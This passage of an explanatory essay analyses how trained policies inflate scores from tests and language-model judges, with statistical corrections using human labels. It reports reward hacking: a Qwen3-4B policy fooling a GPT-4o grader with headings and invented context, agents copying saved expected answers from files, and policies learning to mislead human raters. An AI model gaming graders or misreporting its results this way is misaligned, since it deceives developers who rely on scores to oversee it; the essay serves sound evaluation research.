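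Tests can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting valid solutions, which OpenAI warns can happen when they are written for one particular fix. In a small METR check of 27 problems with failed patches, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

### How training raises the share of wrong programs that pass

Suppose a wrong program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a suite has k tests with independently chosen inputs. The program passes the suite with probability

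(1 − ε)ᵏ

One of METR's tasks in 2025 had 26 tests. A program that fails on 10 per cent of inputs passes all 26 about 6 per cent of the time, and one that fails on 1 per cent of inputs passes them 77 per cent of the time. If four fifths of a policy's wrong programs fail on 10 per cent of inputs and the rest fail on 1 per cent, the FPR is about 0.21. If training reverses these proportions, the FPR rises to 0.63.

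The policy in this example has improved in one respect, since its wrong programs now fail less often. Whether that matters depends on the use. An error on 1 per cent of inputs may be acceptable on a website but probably not in a payment system.

Real test suites are usually fixed, which gives training a more direct way to raise the score, because a program that handles only the tested inputs always passes. If the policy can see the tests, it can write the expected outputs into the code. Hiding the tests prevents this, but the policy can still learn what tests of this kind tend to leave out. For example, if they never check what happens when two users change a file at once, a program that loses one user's changes gets the same reward as one that keeps both. New tasks with tests written in the same style will not reveal the problem.

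METR's comparisons do not test this directly, because METR did not train any of the models, but the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the pattern. The pass rate rose sharply, and so did the number of patches that passed the tests but that maintainers said had faults in their core function. The two models differ in many ways, so this does not show that training on tests was the cause. METR had already warned in 2025 that pushing up scores of this kind could make reward hacking worse.

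### What a stronger policy changes

If the kernel is correct and the statements are fixed, a stronger policy proves more theorems but cannot get the kernel to accept an invalid proof. The score therefore remains reliable even if the policy becomes far better at mathematics than anyone who wrote the checker, and defences that rely on a capable judge or light optimisation are unnecessary.

Actual kernels have bugs, and stronger models are better at finding them. Besides the Collatz case, a release note from Lean (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the damage is easier to repair than with a language-model judge. Once someone fixes the bug, anyone can run the corrected kernel on all the old proofs and see which fail, so a developer can correct past scores as well as future ones.

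A developer can only partly repair a test suite by adding a test for each fault that comes to light, rerunning the old programs and correcting their scores. The suite will still omit other behaviour, and a stronger policy will find more ways to pass without doing the whole job. Tests not used in training help most when they also check for different kinds of failure. Even then, they can't measure whether the code is readable enough for the next person to maintain, and poor readability was often why the maintainers in METR's study rejected a working patch.

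## A judge that sees the reference answer: GPT-4o grading short factual questions

Developers often have the right answer to a factual question, but a policy can word it in many ways. An exact text comparison would reject "24 June 1896" if the answer key has "June 24, 1896". Many developers therefore show a language model the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. The judge does not need to know the fact, and comparing two names or dates is much easier than recalling one.

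SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, uses such a judge. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that a question entered the set only if two people independently gave the same answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A prompted model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with only two of the grades. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with instructions adapted from SimpleQA's, agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 responses. Both results are excellent, but the responses came from ordinary models, not from a policy trained to get high grades from the grader.

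### One run in sixteen

Jinyan Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes what happened when GPT-4o used SimpleQA's grading instructions to supply a training reward. The project was meant to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their other skills. Su trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, each on four mixtures of rewards:

- mathematics only
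- factual questions from the HotpotQA set only
- 45 per cent of each, plus 10 per cent for declining unanswerable questions
- 40 per cent of each, plus 20 per cent for declining unanswerable questions

For HotpotQA, the policy earned 1 if GPT-4o graded its answer correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also graded the policies on 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified, which played no part in training. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025).

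Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. The exception was Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. GPT-4o accepted about 5 per cent of its SimpleQA answers for the first 400 steps, but this rose to about 95 per cent within a few hundred more steps. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30 to 95 per cent.

The new score was too high to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested without web search, got 55.3 per cent of the 1,000 questions right, and GPT-4o got 34.4 per cent. A model with 4 billion parameters could hardly have learned so many obscure facts by training on other questions.

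Su then examined the policy's answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3 per cent of them, but only 6.7 per cent of the 150 contained the reference answer. (The post's summary mistakenly calls the 6.7 per cent a share of the accepted answers.) The 95 per cent comes from the curves recorded during training, and the post does not explain why 31.3 per cent is so much lower. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the standard error is below 4 points. The policy may have partly lost the behaviour by the end, or the two evaluations may have used different settings. The inflation was therefore about 25 points in the final sample and nearly 90 in the training curves.

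### Searching for the reference answer

The percentages for the fixed sample correspond to these counts:

| Qwen3-4B, 150 SimpleQA questions | Accepted by GPT-4o | Contain the reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| After training on HotpotQA | 47 | 10 | 7 |

GPT-4o accepted 39 more answers after training, but the number of accepted answers that contained the reference did not change. If answers that contain the reference are right and all others are wrong, the judge's false positive rate rose from under 1 per cent (1 of 138 wrong answers) to 29 per cent (40 of 140).

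String matching measures correctness only roughly, though. Su's test looked for the reference answer or its significant words, so it can miss a correct date in another format or a number that is close enough. For example, SimpleQA Verified gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738 but allows anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022, so 33.77 is correct but does not match. The test can also count a wrong answer as right if the response mentions the correct name before settling on another. This may be why GPT-4o rejected five of the twelve matching answers before training.

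These errors are unlikely to explain the result. For the gain to be real, string matching would have to have missed about 40 correct answers after training, though it missed at most one of the accepted answers before training. An accuracy of 31.3 per cent would also put the small policy above Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 27.8 per cent in the tests by Haas and colleagues. The gain was almost certainly false, but the policy's true accuracy may differ from 6.7 per cent by a few points, and someone would have to read the 40 unmatched answers to find out.

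### Noise, bias and formatting

A judge that sometimes gives the same answer different grades might accept unusually many answers in a single round, so Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. It accepted 32 to 34 per cent of the SimpleQA answers each time, and 95 to 97 per cent of answers got the same grade in all five rounds.

The agreement on individual answers is stronger evidence than the stability of the total. If GPT-4o had accepted each answer at random with probability 0.3, the total would still have varied by only about 4 points between rounds, but just 17 per cent of the answers would have received the same grade all five times. Repeated grading therefore rules out random errors as the main cause. It can't rule out that the answers were right, because an accurate judge would be just as consistent, so the evidence on whether they were right comes from the string match.

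The policy had developed a distinctive style. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent of its responses contained headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run. Invented "Key context" sections appeared in 55 per cent of its responses, compared with at most 13 per cent of those in any other run. Its responses were also longer and had more bold text and bullet points.

To test whether this style affected the grades, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the responses of several models, with instructions to leave the answers unchanged. The same judge then graded the reformatted responses. Su also ran a version of the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting.

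| Training of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Original score | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | not given |
| Mixture with 10% unanswerable | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixture with 10% unanswerable | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
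| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's reformatting raised the other models' scores by 7 to 13 points, although those models had learned nothing new. If the reformatting didn't change the content of the answers, this judge can give a higher score to an answer that is no better, and it had this weakness before any policy exploited it.

But GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of the questions themselves. GPT-5 got 50.9 per cent of SimpleQA Verified right, so it could have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Such corrections would explain its larger effect as well as better formatting would. Su reports no check that the answers stayed the same, though repeating the string match on the reformatted responses would be a simple one.

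Su also argues that the exploiting policy had already found the style that suited the judge best, so any reformatting would move it away from that style. Three of the policy's four scores fit this, falling by 1 to 5 points, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, about as much as the other models' scores. Formatting may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's reformatting raised the untrained model to 17.3 per cent, less than half of the way to 31.3. The invented context may have made up some of the difference, because it gives the judge false reasons to believe the answer. Grading the policy's responses after removing the headings, and again after also removing the invented context, would separate the two effects.

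### How much a reference helps

Reference answers may still be useful. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested their value on questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. Experts judged 1,200 responses from six models, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa, on which perfect agreement is 1, to measure how well language-model judges agreed with the experts.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
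|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

A human reference answer helped most on questions the judge could not answer itself. The small Qwen judge with a human reference agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without a reference. A human reference can therefore make up for a judge's lack of knowledge, unlike an answer the judge writes itself.

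But the reference has to be right. On questions GPT-4o could answer, judges given a subtly wrong reference reached a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for judges given no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for an older benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned.

Even with a reference, a judge can grade partly from its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. When the replacements were random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference because those answers conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss from 49 to 34 points. GPT-5 lost only about 2 points, although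 stronger models may still have the problem (*Task Matters*, 2025).

Such conflicts probably did not cause Su's result, since they matter less for obscure facts, on which the judge has no firm belief. But they are further evidence that the verdict depends on more than comparing the response with the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges given the reference, including GPT-4o, sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. In one of their training runs, the policy collapsed into producing such responses.

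### A shorter prompt and no recurrence

After the incident, Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt. It gives the judge the question and both answers, asks whether the answers mean the same thing, and allows a one-word reply.

 

The post does not name the new judge model. The new judge grades responses in both training and evaluation, and Su has seen no reward hacking in many further runs.

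This is mild evidence that the new judge is harder to exploit. Twelve of the original sixteen runs used GPT-4o's grades of HotpotQA answers as a reward, and one of them went wrong. Su doesn't say how many further runs used the new judge. If it were just as easy to exploit, ten runs would still have a 42 per cent chance of all going well, and it would take 35 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Luck can matter a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists an experiment with a language-model judge in which training collapsed for five of ten random seeds.

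Another case could also be hard to notice. The first stood out because the score jumped suddenly in one run. If a policy gradually learned to exploit the new judge, or if every policy exploited it about equally, the curves would look like ordinary progress. The evaluation would not reveal the problem, because it uses the same judge.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show that a judge can have exploitable flaws even when training reveals none. They trained mathematics policies with small judges that saw the correct answer. One judge, fine-tuned for the task, was more accurate on a fixed test than the model it was fine-tuned from, but the policy began to exploit it after about 450 steps. Training with the original model as the judge showed no sign of exploitation, but that model accepted more than 20 per cent of the worthless responses, of several kinds,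 that the researchers gave it in a direct test. They suspect their policy was too weak to find these flaws.

Three further tests would make Su's conclusion much stronger:

1. The new judge could grade the 150 saved responses that fooled the old one, along with the reformatted responses.
2. Qwen3-4B could train on HotpotQA again with the new judge, using several random seeds and continuing well past step 400.
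3. In every run, a program could search the accepted answers for the reference, and a person could read those without a match.

The third test is the most important because it can reveal new tricks as well as the old one. Even so, if a person checked 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and found no mistakes, up to about 3 per cent of all accepted answers could still be wrong. A developer could correct the score statistically if the sample also included rejected answers.

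Testing a judge with known tricks takes less work. Lyu and colleagues gave two recent Qwen judges the reference and a set of worthless responses to 471 problems. One judge accepted a single symbol as the answer to 84.7 per cent of the problems, while the other accepted each response at most 1.5 per cent of the time. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test of AI agents, reports an outcome similar to Su's. An agent learned to exploit the judge, and the researchers saw no further exploitation after they added a check. They also tested their judge on actions they had altered in ways known to keep them correct or make them incorrect. Such tests can show that a known weakness is gone, but they can't cover tricks that nobody has thought of.

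### The same answer key in two places

Su used the reference answers in two ways. In the judge's prompt, they gave GPT-4o the facts it needed, but its verdict still depended on the policy's text, and training rewarded any text that GPT-4o accepted. Su also used string matching against the same kind of answer key, which revealed the false gain. String matching is far cruder than GPT-4o's grading, but it worked because training had never rewarded the policy for passing it. If it had, the policy could have learned to list a dozen names in every response, and the match would no longer have been a useful check.

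Showing the judge the reference answer is therefore not a ground-truth check, which keeps the labels hidden from the judge, as Zhou's exact-match audit did. A language model can sometimes stand in for those labels. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.93), then had it grade 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which revealed that the policy was exploiting their judge. GPT-4o was useful there as an outside check, but in Su's experiment it was the training judge and the policy exploited it.

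A developer could instead let a program compare the answers and supply the reward. Huang and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of the mathematical answers such programs accepted were right. But the programs also rejected 14 per cent of right answers on average, and a larger share of those from stronger models. Having a language model review the rejected answers recovered some of the right ones and improved training. It also gave the policy a judge to exploit, and the run that went wrong after 450 steps used this setup.

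A judge with a correct reference answer can remain useful after the policy surpasses the judge in factual knowledge, because the reference supplies the facts. The judge may still score certain kinds of text too highly, and a more capable policy may be better at finding them. In Su's experiment, only the smallest of the four policies found the exploit, but each combination of model and reward was run only once, so this could easily be chance.

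## Correcting the judge's score with human labels

A developer without an answer key can still pay people to label a sample of the policy's answers and compare their labels with the judge's. According to *Can I use the same model for both the main task*, the guide on Hamel Husain's website, a model that passes this check can both do the work and grade it, because grading is a different task. If the judge answers one narrow yes-or-no question, developers can usually adjust it until it agrees with people's labels. The guide is about evaluating products and does not cover a policy that has trained on the judge's verdicts.

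The judge's error rates don't have to be perfect, because a developer who knows them can correct the score.

### Two corrections

The pass-rate formula gives the judge's score p in terms of the true accuracy θ. Solving it for θ gives the *misclassification correction*:

θ̂ = (p − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. Before training, the online shop's judge had a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, and it accepted 65 per cent of the answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.60, which matches the true accuracy.

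*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's score without using the two error rates. The developer measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the people's on the labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the unlabelled answers. If people accept 120 of 200 labelled answers and the judge accepts 130, the difference is 0.05, and a score of 0.65 on the unlabelled answers becomes 0.60.

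A tuned version of PPI gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = (share of labelled answers that are right) + λ · (p − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary PPI is more precise than the misclassification correction in large samples. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the tuned version with the best λ reaches the highest precision possible without further assumptions.

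The misclassification correction requires TPR and FPR to be the same for the labelled answers as for the tested ones, but the share of right answers may differ. PPI requires the judge's average error to be the same, and that error depends on the share of right answers as well as on TPR and FPR. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and 25 per cent of the labelled answers are right. The judge's score on them is then 20 points too high. If half the tested answers are right, the score on those is only 10 points too high, but PPI still subtracts 20 points and gives 0.40. The misclassification correction gives the true value, 0.50. In simulations of this kind by Lee and colleagues, the misclassification correction was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased.

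That advantage depends on the judge's error rates for right and wrong answers staying the same wherever the answers come from. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable because developers normally use one judge and one prompt throughout, though they warn that differences in length or style could break the assumption. They suggest, for example, estimating error rates separately for short and long answers. This helps with features that someone has thought of, but training can also change other features that affect the judge's errors.

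If the labels were collected before training, training on the judge breaks the assumptions of both methods because it raises the FPR. This can happen without any change to the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that only rewrote the prompt of a contract-checking agent. The new prompt made the agent fill every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

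### Old labels and a trained policy

The experiment in which a model trained on its own grading of school mathematics shows how large the mistake can be. In one of Zhou's runs, the judge's TPR was 0.964 before training and 0.965 afterwards, while its FPR rose from 0.651 to 0.906. The policy was right about 20 per cent of the time throughout. The following calculation uses these rates as an illustration and does not appear in Zhou's results.

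After training, the pass rate is 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.918. A developer who corrects it with the rates from before training gets

(0.918 − 0.651) ÷ (0.964 − 0.651) ≈ 0.85

for a policy whose true accuracy is 0.20.

| Estimate of the policy's accuracy | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 0.714 | 0.918 | 0.204 |
| PPI with labels from before training | 0.200 | 0.404 | 0.204 |
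| Misclassification correction with old rates | 0.200 | 0.852 | 0.652 |
| Misclassification correction with fresh rates | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

PPI subtracts the same amount from both scores, so the false gain stays at 20 points. The misclassification correction divides that gain by 0.313, which raises it to 65 points. For a claim of improvement, correcting with old rates is therefore much worse than not correcting. A corrected accuracy above 1 would be an obvious warning, but that would take a pass rate above 0.964.

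Correcting with the new TPR and FPR gives the right answer, but the divisor is now only 0.059, so an error of one point in the pass rate moves the estimate by about 17 points, compared with 3 before training. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, chance variation in the pass rate on Zhou's 1,319 test problems would give the corrected accuracy a standard error of 13 points.

The new rates also have to come from labels. If the judge has graded so many answers that p is known exactly, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

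[(1 − θ)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labelled sample. For a standard error of 5 points, the developer in this example would need about 8,600 randomly chosen labelled answers. Ignoring the judge and simply reporting the share of answers that people marked as right would take 64.

This is an extreme case, but even with ordinary judges the correction is often less precise than using the same number of labels directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction is more precise only if that accuracy is at least about 85 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The main advantage of the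 misclassification correction is therefore that a developer can reuse old labels, but training on the judge makes those labels invalid.

### Reusing labels from another model

Ranking models raises the same problem when someone labels one model's answers and applies the resulting error rates to its rivals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, neither of which had trained on the judges. On difficult multiple-choice biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

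| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Misclassification correction, shared rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Misclassification correction, separate rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.137 |
| True lead | +0.048 | +0.048 |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared rates made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The corrected 95 per cent intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. This happened because both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large's discrimination was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate rates for each model removed most of the bias but gave intervals about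 one unit wide. PPI put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's discrimination for each model, the difference, and the uncertainty of that difference. A large difference is a good reason not to share rates, but a small one does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in discrimination included zero, yet the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

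The judge is also likely to score a policy differently before and after the policy is trained on it. If one model in a ranking has trained on the judge and the others haven't, every model in the ranking needs its own human labels.

### What a judge adds to fresh labels

Once a developer has labels for a random sample of the current policy's answers, PPI is valid however the policy was trained. It remains to ask how many labels the judge saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For right-or-wrong verdicts,

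ρ² = θ(1 − θ) · (TPR − FPR)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, tuned PPI makes each human label as informative as 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, and no other unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can do better. In the example from Zhou's run, using the verdicts is equivalent to having about 8 per cent more fresh labels before training and less than 1 per cent more afterwards. Training has removed almost all the useful information from the verdicts, so the developer might as well use the labels alone.

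Developers usually report how often the judge and people agree, rather than ρ, but agreement is a poor guide to how many human labels the judge can save. Suppose a policy is right 95 per cent of the time, and a judge accepts 95 per cent of its answers at random. The judge and people agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) and the judge's score isn't inflated, but ρ is zero, so the judge can't save any labels.

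A judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement rate r can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by as much as 1 − r. Because it might overstate one model and understate the other, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true gap exceeds 2(1 − r). At 85 per cent agreement, about what the judges on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench reached with experts, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points. To guarantee the correct ranking for a gap of 2 points, agreement would have to exceed 99 per cent for both models.

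The worst case is not far-fetched. Take yes-or-no questions and use the judge's own answers as the key. Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of the questions, and a better policy is right on all of those and on some others. The policy matches the key wherever the judge is right. On the remaining questions it matches only when it makes the judge's mistake, so its score is

0.80 + (1 − θ)

If the policy improves from 85 to 95 per cent, its score falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Among several such policies, the judge ranks the best one last. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B, which answered 79 per cent of questions correctly on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, to score the ten best models on that benchmark at the time. The ranking was badly out of order, though not completely reversed. But when they simulated a judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time and made its mistakes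 at random, the ranking stayed almost perfect. A judge's mistakes harm a ranking most when they depend on which model wrote the answer, and training on the judge creates that dependence.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem applies when the policy's answers are correct at least as often as the judge's verdicts, and both are correct at least half the time. In that case, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even if it grades millions of answers.

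The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Replace each verdict with r, the probability that an answer with that verdict is right. If ρ² is the share of the variation in correctness that the verdict explains, the average of r(1 − r) is (1 − ρ²) · θ(1 − θ).
2. Imagine a guesser that calls each answer right with probability r. It is correct with probability r² + (1 − r)², which equals 1 − 2r(1 − r).
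3. Some algebra shows that if the judge is correct at most a share θ of the time, so is this guesser. The average of r(1 − r) is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2.
4. Combining this with the first step gives (1 − ρ²) · θ(1 − θ) ≥ (1 − θ)/2, and so ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2θ). Since θ cannot exceed 1, ρ² cannot exceed 1/2.

A judge gets close to the limit only if the policy is almost always right and the judge rejects every wrong answer, along with about as many right ones. In the yes-or-no example, where the policy is right whenever the judge is, each human label used with the judge's scores is worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone.

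If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the policy, the factor is at most 2/ε. A judge with a tenth of the policy's mistakes could therefore make each label worth up to 20 labels. Either the capability gap or the verification gap can lower ε by reducing the judge's mistakes. As the policy catches up with the judge, ε rises towards 1 and most of the possible saving disappears.

In practice the savings were smaller. On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and was often much lower. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded 2 for a model 5 points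 less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved.

The limit applies to random sampling. A developer could instead divide the questions by subject and correct each group separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues computed the factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. It never exceeded 2 when GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B. When Claude, which was stronger than GPT-4, judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

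Halving the cost of expert labels is still worthwhile, but for many purposes a small sample of human labels is enough without a judge. In the third row of the shop's table, the policy is right 60 per cent of the time and its judge score is 0.80. If the shop had staff mark 100 of the trained policy's answers, the 95 per cent interval would be about 10 points either side of the result, which is narrow enough to show that 0.80 is too high.

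### Tuning the judge until it passes

The guide advises developers to adjust a judge until it agrees with people. But a developer who tries many prompts on the same labels will tend to choose one that suits those particular answers better than new ones.

Wahi tuned a judge to rate code from 1 to 5. The judge gave exactly the reference score for 80 per cent of the subset used for tuning, which had 15 code directories (10 according to another passage of the paper). With the same prompt, it did so for 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54 and the judge still matched the reference score on 12 of them, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

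Part of the drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. The comparison therefore mixes disagreement with people and disagreement with another model, and the judge may be better than 51.9 per cent suggests.

The sample was also so small that some drop was likely. A judge whose true agreement is 52 per cent has about a 2.5 per cent chance of matching at least 12 of 15 labels. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will match that many. Prompts for one model tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers this chance, but the best result from several attempts will still usually be higher than the judge's true agreement. The developer can avoid this bias by keeping a second set of labels and using it only once,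 after tuning.

The policy must also have no access to those labels. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. An agent that did this passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68.1 per cent in a clean environment. A badly written test case revealed the cheating, because it required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest reading would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

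### Has the judge changed, or the system?

A correction can also go out of date because the judge changes. Many developers use a judge through a company's online service, and the company may update the model without notice. If the scores then fall, either the system has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge keeps rescoring them. Since neither the answers nor the human scores change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

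If a developer checks for a shift after every new score, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will eventually give a false alarm. In Li's simulations, a standard test repeated in this way raised an alarm in 67 to 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The developer can therefore check the total as often as desired.

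With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new answers, the method detected a real change of judge model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It was also tested with a stricter judging prompt, which lowered the scores and made the system look worse. It wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second. With 50 anchors and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change of judge model in only 7 per cent of runs.

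Anchors give no protection against a policy that has learned to exploit an unchanged judge, because the judge's scores for the old answers stay the same while its FPR on the policy's new answers rises. Li's main monitor would not detect the exploitation either, because it responds only to falling scores and exploitation raises them. A developer who trains on a judge therefore needs fresh labels for the current policy's answers as well as anchors. If the judge's error rates on the fresh answers change while its scores on the anchors do not, the policy caused the change.

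### When the labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, but sometimes the labels are wrong even though the people who supplied them were right. In one of Wahi's systems, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels, marking a contract as compliant whenever the comment lacked a certain phrase. One reviewer wrote that a contract broke the rules because it lacked required tax clauses, and the program recorded it as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked it wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

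Human mistakes affect a corrected score just as a judge's mistakes affect an uncorrected one. Suppose people accept 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the policy is right 20 per cent of the time. Its accuracy according to the labels is then 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 27 per cent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and people accept 30 per cent of them, the figure rises to 43 per cent, though the policy is right no more often than before. The corrected score would show this 16-point gain even with fresh labels and a perfect correction.

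In 2024 Wen and colleagues reported that policies trained on human approval can learn to mislead the people who rate them. Evaluating such a policy with human ratings is circular, because people were also the judge that trained it. A policy trained on an automatic judge has not been directly rewarded for deceiving people, so human labels are a more independent check on it. They are less independent if the judge learned from human preferences, because answers that exploit the judge may then also appeal to people.

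A developer can measure the labellers' error rates and correct for them too. METR's adjustment of its maintainers' acceptance rates was a misclassification correction with a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of zero, so it did not account for bad patches that the maintainers accepted. Measuring that FPR would require bad patches from the current models and a more reliable way to identify them, such as longer review or extensive testing.

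Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human raters. If hired raters are less accurate at judging the policy's answers than the policy is at answering, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many raters the developer hires.
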